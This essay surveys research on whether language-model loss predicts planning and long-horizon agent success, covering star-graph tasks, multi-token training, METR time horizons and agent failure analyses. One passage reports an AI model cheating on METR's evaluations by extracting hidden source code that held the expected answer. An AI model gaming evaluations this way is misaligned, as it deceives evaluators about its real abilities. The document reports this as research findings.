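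The myopia gap grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All these experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, which leave a model little to prepare for, so they are weak evidence about foresight over thousands of tokens. A small myopia gap is also compatible with a lot of lookahead, because a model trained without the later loss terms still has to work out whatever its next token requires.

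*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information a model's computation before an output contains about the tokens it will write later. This information declined steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar but stayed comparatively high on a path-finding task, including in models trained only to predict the next token. How far ahead a model plans seems to depend heavily on how much planning its data require.

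*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These results are good evidence that the planned ending shaped the words before it. However, the plan covered only one line of verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the study doesn't establish that next-token training alone taught it to plan.

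### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that looks easy but that models fail to learn by teacher forcing. In a *star graph*, several arms lead out from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between those two nodes. If the arms are 7→4→9→1 and 7→2→6→8 and the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 2, 6, 8. A person could find it by following the edges back from 8 through 6 and 2 to the centre. The numbering changes between examples, so the model has to learn a method for finding the path.

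Training goes wrong as follows:

1. When the model predicts 6, teacher forcing has already supplied the true 2. The model only has to find the edge that starts at 2, and it can find 8 from 6 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.
2. Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on these later nodes is close to zero. They no longer give it any reason to learn to trace an arm back from the goal.
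3. Only the first choice, between 2 and 4, still requires planning. To get it right, the model has to chain several lookups, and a single wrong lookup makes the answer arbitrary. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps there would be 100,000 possible chains, and an almost correct one would do no better than a guess.
4. At test time, the model picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

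Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing. This happened with a small Transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its arm almost perfectly on most graphs, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

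This failure does appear in the loss. A model that guesses evenly between two arms has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at the first node, where a planner would have none. Further training doesn't remove this loss. Exposure bias doesn't explain it either, because the model goes wrong at the first choice, before it has written anything that could mislead it. The chain-rule argument still holds, since a perfect predictor would solve the task, but the failure shows that enough ordinary training won't always bring a model close to that predictor.

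### Changing what the model has to predict

Reversing the answer makes the task easy. If the model has to write 8, 6, 2, 7, it can find each node with one lookup, and even models trained from scratch learn to do this.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried *teacherless* training, which keeps the normal order but replaces the true path nodes in the input with a dummy token, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the model could not fit even the training data. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model was learning to work backwards.

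*Multi-token prediction* is a milder change. The model still reads the true text, but at each position it also predicts one or more tokens beyond the next. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which separate output layers make these extra predictions, which are not used when the model generates text. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, training with one extra token reached 100% accuracy with half a million examples. Ordinary training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

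Huang and colleagues analysed how this works in a simplified two-layer Transformer on three-node paths. When the model chooses the middle node, the token after next is the goal, which is already in the prompt. The extra prediction therefore gives the first layer a clear signal to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads to it. With ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers are entangled, and the model doesn't learn this method.

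The gains on other tasks varied widely. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with ordinary training to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

These gains may come with a higher next-token loss. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three training objectives that predict additional tokens made next-token prediction significantly worse on synthetic short stories. (The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict its next internal state, solved close to 100% of star graphs.) If multi-token training improves planning but raises next-token loss, choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the worse planner.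 The two effects were found on different tasks, so the evidence doesn't show that they occur together in one model.

### Whether the failure carries over to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens when a model learns to write stories. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author had to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that reads the novel's actual conflict and backstory can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction, and may never learn that the earlier parts had to fit it. Such a model would invent conflicts without planning how to resolve them, then write contrived endings. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't test this conjecture and acknowledge that doing so would be difficult.

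Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the wider claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Frydenlund confirmed that ordinary training fails on the original task, even on graphs of nine nodes with a constant supply of new examples, but found that small changes made the task learnable. One change was to hide some of the true nodes in the input or replace them with random ones. If the model has to predict 6 while 2 is hidden, it can't use the shortcut and may instead trace back from 8. Those steps are part of the chain it needs for predicting 2. In another change, Frydenlund left the input nodes visible and listed each arm's edges in order, mixed in with the edges of other arms.

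Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only obstacle and that a model can learn the task even when nothing prevents the shortcut. The model needs a way to learn the long chain in smaller pieces. The original task is hard partly because it has only one difficult choice and no easier versions of that choice to learn from. Frydenlund's changes show that ordinary training can teach some planning, but they worked less well as the graphs grew, so they don't show that it can teach long plans.

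Natural text seems more like the modified task than the original. It contains short plans as well as long ones, and a reader halfway through a story needs less foresight to guess the ending than a reader on the first page. Even a rough idea of where a story is going makes its opening somewhat easier to predict, whereas a nearly correct chain of lookups in a star graph does not help.

Huang and colleagues' experiments with binary trees support this view. Every node along the path branches, so the model can't use the shortcut of following the only outgoing edge. Results from ordinary next-token training improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token training did better in most settings. They attribute the improvement to the absence of the shortcut. Frydenlund's explanation also fits, because choices near the goal require only a short search and give the model practice for longer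 searches.

When the plan behind a text is still too hard to infer, developers can edit the training data. *Looking beyond the next token* inserts information about later text, such as a subgoal, at an earlier point. A model trained with ordinary teacher forcing can then solve star graphs, because the plan is now in the text for the model to read and learn to predict.

### Planning in a controlled training set

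*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* tests how three features of the training data affect plans of up to about 20 steps. The researchers built a crafting game with settings such as alchemy and farming. At each step, the model chooses items from its inventory to combine and the game returns the result, until the model produces a target item or runs out of steps. The recipes are invented and the models start from random parameters, so they can learn the game only from the training data. Short tasks need 1 to 5 steps, medium tasks 6 to 8 and long tasks at least 9. Each model attempted each of 1,440 test tasks eight times.

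Some models learned from records of actions alone. Others also learned from written reasoning that named the target, stated its recipe, checked the inventory and worked back to something the model could make immediately. The reasoning raised the average success rate by 9.4 percentage points on short tasks (from 89.5% to 98.9%), 39.3 on medium tasks and 45.8 on long ones. Models trained only on actions learned faster at first but levelled off lower.

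This reasoning works backwards from the goal, so it helps with the first action much as reversing the answer helps with a star graph. It also states the recipes, which a model trained only on actions has to infer. We therefore can't attribute the gain to state tracking alone.

**Composing short skills.** The researchers next varied the number of longer tasks in the training data. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that a model completed in at least one of eight attempts.

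| Training data | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All short, 5% of medium | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| All short and medium, 5% of long | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| All short and medium, 50% of long | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

A model trained only on short tasks could hardly ever chain the same skills into a longer plan. A forecaster could not have inferred success on long tasks from low loss on short ones. Adding a few longer examples to the training data made a large difference, though the exact figures look unstable. For example, the model succeeded in 87.7% of its attempts at medium tasks when trained on all the medium tasks and no long ones, but adding 5% of the long tasks cut that to 41.6%. Commercial models learn from far more varied text and may be better at combining skills than this small model.

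Finally, the researchers mixed records of good play with flawed records that omit the reasoning and contain poor choices. With four good styles of record and no flawed ones, the average success rate over all task lengths was 79.3%. It fell to 26.1% with four flawed styles added, and to 15.2% with eight, where the model completed no long tasks.

The researchers attribute this collapse to errors that accumulate over a run. Part of it has a simpler explanation, because a good predictor of mixed data should reproduce the flawed play as often as it occurs. If the data contained equal amounts of each style and the model kept to one style throughout a run, its success rate would fall to about 40% and then 26% without any other loss of skill. The measured rates are even lower. Accumulating errors could explain the remaining drop, but so could the smaller number of good examples, since the total amount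 of data stayed the same. The flawed records also lack reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by bad decisions from the harm done by missing reasoning.

On-policy distillation from a strong teacher on short tasks raised the half-flawed model's overall success rate from 26.1% to 42.7%, so pretraining had taught the model more than its earlier behaviour showed.

### Using loss to reward thought

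In the crafting game, researchers supplied the reasoning. Most ordinary text leaves out the thinking behind it, so Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write its own. RLP, short for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, asks the model to write a short chain of thought before it predicts a token of existing text. It then scores the thought:

reward = ln p(true token | context, thought) − ln p̄(true token | context)

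The second probability, p̄, comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, its reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the copy's next-token loss without the thought minus the model's loss with it, so training favours thoughts that lower the loss.

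A thought can involve many steps even though its reward depends on one token. In a star graph with two arms, a thought that traced the path back from the goal could let the model predict the first node with certainty, for a reward of up to 0.69 nats. The model would have to produce such a thought by chance before training could reinforce it, so rewarding thoughts doesn't remove the search problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified.

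Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the ordinarily pretrained model scored 39.9. They report that the advantage remained when ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much data to match RLP's compute.

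Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence that the thoughts lowered loss. A positive reward shows that the model predicted better with a thought than its recent copy did without one. This difference could also grow if the copy became worse at predicting without thoughts, which is possible because RLP updates the model only through the thoughts it writes.

The usual scaling laws describe the loss of a model that predicts each token immediately. They leave out any improvement from thinking first, which matters for agents that write pages of reasoning before they act. RLP includes some of that reasoning in the loss, but it still takes the true token from recorded text. It therefore rewards a thought for predicting what the writer did next, whether or not the writer chose well.

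## How errors add up over long agent runs

An agent with a good plan can still fail by getting one step wrong, and a longer run has more steps to get wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this observation to argue against language models. If a model makes an error with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is

success = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step run 37% of the time and a 500-step run less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. They also assume that the model never repairs an error, so a single one ruins the run.

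### What small gains in accuracy do

Under the same assumptions, the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that this formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's. Once a model is fairly accurate, a tiny improvement in accuracy at each step lets it finish much longer tasks.

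| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer. To double the task length, a model has to halve its error rate, and each halving adds less accuracy than the one before. Someone who tests only single steps could therefore conclude that progress has nearly stopped while task length is growing exponentially.

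Loss curves flatten in a similar way, so small improvements in loss don't show that agents have stopped improving. But the formula takes e as an input, so it can't be used to calculate how far e falls for a given drop in loss.

Fixing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the model that errs on 1% of its steps notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the 50% point moves from 69 steps to 693. A run of that length would contain about seven errors on average, but the agent would still finish half the time. It would do much worse in a setting where errors are permanent, which is also the setting that produces the T²ε bound in behaviour cloning.

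The other assumption, that errors are independent, can be wrong in ways that make long runs either more or less likely to succeed. If half of an agent's runs never go wrong and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate at the start is still 1%. But 57% of the runs would complete 100 steps, and the half that never go wrong would complete any number of steps. If instead each error makes the next one more likely, an agent that could have completed its task despite a few mistakes may get steadily worse.

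### A task with nothing to plan

Long-run benchmarks such as Vending-Bench, which tests whether autonomous agents stay coherent, require both planning and execution. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone. Their prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and has no choices to make.

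They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached 69. Larger models lasted longer, although their accuracy on the first turn had almost no room to improve. (With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues didn't try to fit a scaling law.)

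Accuracy fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so the drop wasn't just early mistakes carrying over into later totals. To find the cause, they rewrote the history the model saw so that its answers were all correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

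- After a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start. Length alone did some harm.
- The more wrong answers the history contained, the lower the accuracy became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*.

Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs, but scale did not reduce self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in that history rose.

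Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each answer from a history of correct ones. A loss measured this way would have revealed the smaller models' trouble with length and given the largest models an excellent result, but it would have missed self-conditioning entirely. Models with lower loss might even self-condition more, because in ordinary text a page of wrong sums is probably followed by more wrong sums, and a good predictor should expect them. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt, which is to produce the most likely continuation of whatever they are given.

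The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely ones, or it may have helped that the software deletes their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason. Asking a model to check its answers was not enough. If deletion is what helps, then the same weights, with the same loss, may or may not show self-conditioning depending on what the surrounding software keeps.

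Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have got about 99.99% of the words right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%. A test on single words would show little difference between the two, even though GPT-5 could add up about 18 times as many words in a turn.

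These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is a narrow test. The model gets no feedback when its total is wrong, whereas a real agent often gets an error message. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's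 running time, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do a task that takes a person two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human time, in the way that radioactive atoms decay. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

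This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also makes a prediction that anyone can check, because it fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

When Ord proposed this, METR's best result was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the prediction was close enough given the noise in the data. METR's later results fit worse. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. The values below are in minutes of human time, on METR's original task set.

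| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but nearly the same 80% horizon. Its 50% figure is very uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributes to limited data. Still, all four measured values are below the prediction, and the gap widens with each successive model.

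Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the replacement is the Weibull distribution, which has a second parameter, k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Another researcher fitted METR's data and found a k below 1 for every model, around 0.6 for most agents, and a k of 0.37 for humans. Newer models did better because λ had grown, which lowers the failure rate throughout the task, while k had hardly changed.

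For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is much closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k nearer the human value, which would have explained the discrepancy, and was "pretty puzzled" when the estimate was similar to those for other agents.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, where data are scarcest. METR's curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of human time, fits about as well as the Weibull. But in an example Ord gives, the 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve.

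### Falling failure rates or mixed tasks

Ord's revised conclusion is encouraging if it describes what happens within a run. An agent that gets through the first hour of a task would then be less likely to fail in the second, contrary to what we would expect from self-conditioning. But Ord had raised another possible explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

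An agent might face two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of 10 minutes of human work on one kind and 10 hours on the other. Its failure rate stays constant during each task. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes. The ratio is 0.16, half of what a single constant failure rate would give. On hour-long tasks, the agent fails nearly all of the hard kind and completes nearly all of the easy kind, so the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

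METR's data look a lot like this. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of succeeding on each attempt, all six attempts (METR's usual number) would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern on everyday research work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%. Results also varied widely by type of task, with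 a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, which would affect comparisons over time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone is not enough to determine how the failure rate changes during a task. For most models' curves, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same shape, and so would a mixture in which the failure rate rises during every task.

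Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a 30-minute task as on one attempt at a 60-minute task of the same kind. This is true for easy and hard tasks alike, so it remains true after averaging over them. If two successes at 30 minutes are more common than one at 60, the failure rate rises within tasks, and if they are less common, it falls.

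Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no clear evidence in the main analyses that any model's failure rate falls. Comparisons between runs started at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data. In the newer data, they did so for three of the five models that could be tested. The result disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than timed with human experts.

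Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single attempts. If the failure rate were constant, it would be four times shorter.

Compounding errors would produce a rising failure rate, but so would longer tasks getting harder for agents faster than they do for people. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. Zhao's work is also a recent preprint by a single researcher, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code. Its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. For now, time horizons are poor evidence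 of whether agents recover from their errors or their errors compound.

### The newest horizons and their limits

By early 2026 the best agents were completing some of the hardest tasks METR had. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

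When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. Loss on recorded text could not have revealed this cheating, because the model found ways to succeed that the task designers hadn't intended.

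*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks far longer than those in the original set, although the human times for those longer tasks are estimates. Third-hand figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

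A horizon that doubles every four months is hard to explain through pretraining loss alone. If the rate of lasting errors fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling of the horizon would require halving that loss, which takes about 90 times the compute under the Chinchilla law. Three doublings a year would require compute to grow more than 700,000-fold each year, and no developer has scaled up anywhere near that fast. Either small reductions in loss removed a disproportionate share of the errors that matter, or most of the improvement came from other sources, such as post-training, better data or better tools.

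METR's tasks are also easier for agents than much real work. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits very few of them punish single mistakes. An agent that relies on repairing its mistakes might have a much shorter horizon on tasks that do.

Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's essay from the same month, estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the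 gap comes from how people measure the time a human needs for a task, since a specialist who knows a project may finish in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs.

The running-sum task would not count as long by METR's standard. METR considers 1,000 separate one-hour problems to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. People could also share the work of adding up 2,176 numbers. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

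### How long runs fail

Success rates don't show why runs failed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* examines more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated physical tasks. The researchers lengthened the operating system and database tasks by inserting steps, such as a permission check or another filter. They made the longer website and physical tasks by combining several short ones.

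On the physical tasks described earlier, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.41 at the first increase in length. If errors were independent, the agent would have to repeat the shortest task about twelve times for the rate to fall that low. The researchers describe physical tasks on which an agent handles one step reliably but fails completely at three. Something other than repetition must be making the longer tasks harder. For example, a combined task adds work because the agent has to check that it didn't knock over one stack of blocks while building another.

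A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human annotators agreed with each other less well, at 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear, and a single run can belong to several. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. The researchers conclude that larger base models won't be enough. They may be right, but the mix of failures at different task lengths is only indirect evidence, since it doesn't show how each kind of failure changes as models grow.

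Whether teacher-forced loss could have revealed these failures depends on the kind.

During a database migration, one agent made a planning error by deleting the backup before it had finished transferring the data. In a record of an expert doing the same job, the transfer would come first, so a model that expected the deletion at that point would have a higher loss there. The loss would therefore reflect the planning error, but only in a few tokens out of thousands, and only if someone measured it on records of database work.

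In another case, a shell command failed because the agent lacked permission, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. Prediction loss could reveal this kind of error if the test records include failed commands followed by sensible responses. Records of experts whose commands seldom fail would contain few such examples.

Teacher forcing hides the problem of an agent building on its own earlier errors, because the model predicts each token from the reference text rather than from its own output. It would hide self-conditioning for the same reason.

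An agent may ignore an instruction given at the start of a task. If the instruction is still in its context, the model is failing to use distant text, and loss on tokens that depend on that text (as in LongPPL) could reveal the failure. But the software around the model may have cut the instruction or left it out of a summary. The model could then predict well from the complete record and still fail in practice. Restoring the instruction and rerunning the agent would show which had happened.

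Some errors come from unclear tasks. Someone asked an agent to list "churned users" without defining the term, so it guessed that this meant anyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days. The organisation used a different definition. A better agent would have asked, but much of the fault lies with the request, and better prediction would not give a model a definition it had never seen.

### Choosing a direction and learning from results

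In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs by more recent models. They gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In each task, the agent starts with a working but deliberately mediocre program or model and tries to improve it, while an automatic checker scores its attempts. Every model did every task three times.

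Li and colleagues computed three scores from the records of these runs. *Execution* measures how reliably the agent turns an idea into something that works. *Solution framing* measures how quickly its ideas lead to good results. *Feedback control* measures whether it keeps its best result and recovers when a change makes things worse.

| Score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.880 | 0.967 |
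| Solution framing | 0.473 | 0.612 |
| Feedback control | 0.772 | 0.928 |

Framing and execution scores are defined differently, so a framing score of 0.6 doesn't mean that agents are worse at framing than at execution. It is more informative to compare models on the same score. The seven models differed least in execution. By 2026 all of them could usually produce working code, even on jobs lasting hours. They differed more in what they chose to try and how they responded to the result.

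Two models can also reach similar overall results in different ways. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same framing score and nearly the same final score, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

The models recovered from setbacks unevenly, averaging between 32% and 71% on a measure that gives higher scores for regaining lost ground quickly. These percentages are not the share of errors repaired, so they can't be used in the repair calculation above. The model with the lowest score also averaged only 2.5 evaluated rounds per task, which left it little time to recover.

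Teacher-forced loss would be a weak guide to these abilities because it penalises a model for predicting a different but equally good direction from the one the recorded expert took. Feedback control is even harder to measure this way because it involves responding to setbacks the agent itself caused.

The agents were also inconsistent. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged the three attempts at each task, but only 0.122 when they took each model's best attempt. Weaker models could often find a good solution but didn't do so reliably. Each model used the same weights for all three attempts, so its loss on a fixed text would have been identical each time.

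The contents of the agent's context also mattered. Notes from earlier tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Within a task, notes usually preserved useful discoveries, but they sometimes carried a wrong conclusion forward and kept the agent on a mediocre approach. An agent's past work can therefore mislead it even when each step runs without error.

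Li and colleagues ran all seven models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to make the comparison fair. When they switched GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code to tools built by those models' developers, the best scores hardly changed, but the results varied less between runs.

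## What loss predicts about agents built from base models

Teacher-forced loss misses much of what goes wrong in a long run, but it could still rank models correctly. Developers want to know whether it does because turning a base model into an agent takes a lot of compute and engineering, and they have to choose the base model before they can see what kind of agent it makes.

Developers can't choose among base models simply by running them as agents. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a fix counts if the project's tests pass. Five of the six solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solves 80.6% of the issues after post-training. Only Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B solved any (20.2%), and its post-trained version ranks fourth among the six post-trained models. Yu and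 colleagues think this model was probably more familiar with the format of an agent's interactions, not better at coding.

### Testing the step that fixes the bug

Base models do better when they can start from another agent's work. Yu and colleagues collected successful runs by three much stronger agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) and searched each run for the *decisive step*, the first step after which the task's tests pass. If an agent edits the code at steps 6, 11 and 15, and the tests pass only after the third edit, step 15 is decisive. To find this step, they restored the original code, replayed the agent's recorded actions and ran the tests at different points. They chose those points by bisection, which requires fewer test runs but assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing.

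They then gave each base model the record of everything before the decisive step and calculated its loss on the action the agent took there:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it)

B is the length of the action in bytes, so the result is in bits per byte (BPB). The sum leaves out tokens that only format the tool call, such as brackets and field names. Including them weakened the results on every set of trajectories, probably because a base model that has seen few tool calls has a high loss on their punctuation, which has little to do with fixing bugs.

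On runs from the SWE-Pro benchmark, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B had a loss of 0.092 bits per byte (BPB), and the weaker Nemotron-3-Nano had 0.149. For a 500-byte action, that is about 46 bits for Qwen and 75 for Nemotron. Even 46 bits corresponds to odds of about 1 in 70 trillion, so neither model has a realistic chance of writing exactly that action. Neither model needs to reproduce it, because many different edits can fix the same bug.

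Two other tests start from the same point. In the *multiple-choice* test, the model chooses between the working action and three that other language models proposed but that failed the task's tests. It can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it picks a letter. Models often favour a particular letter, so the researchers rotate the options through all four positions and average the probabilities. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original software tasks, accuracy ranged from 29% to 51%, compared with 25% for guessing.

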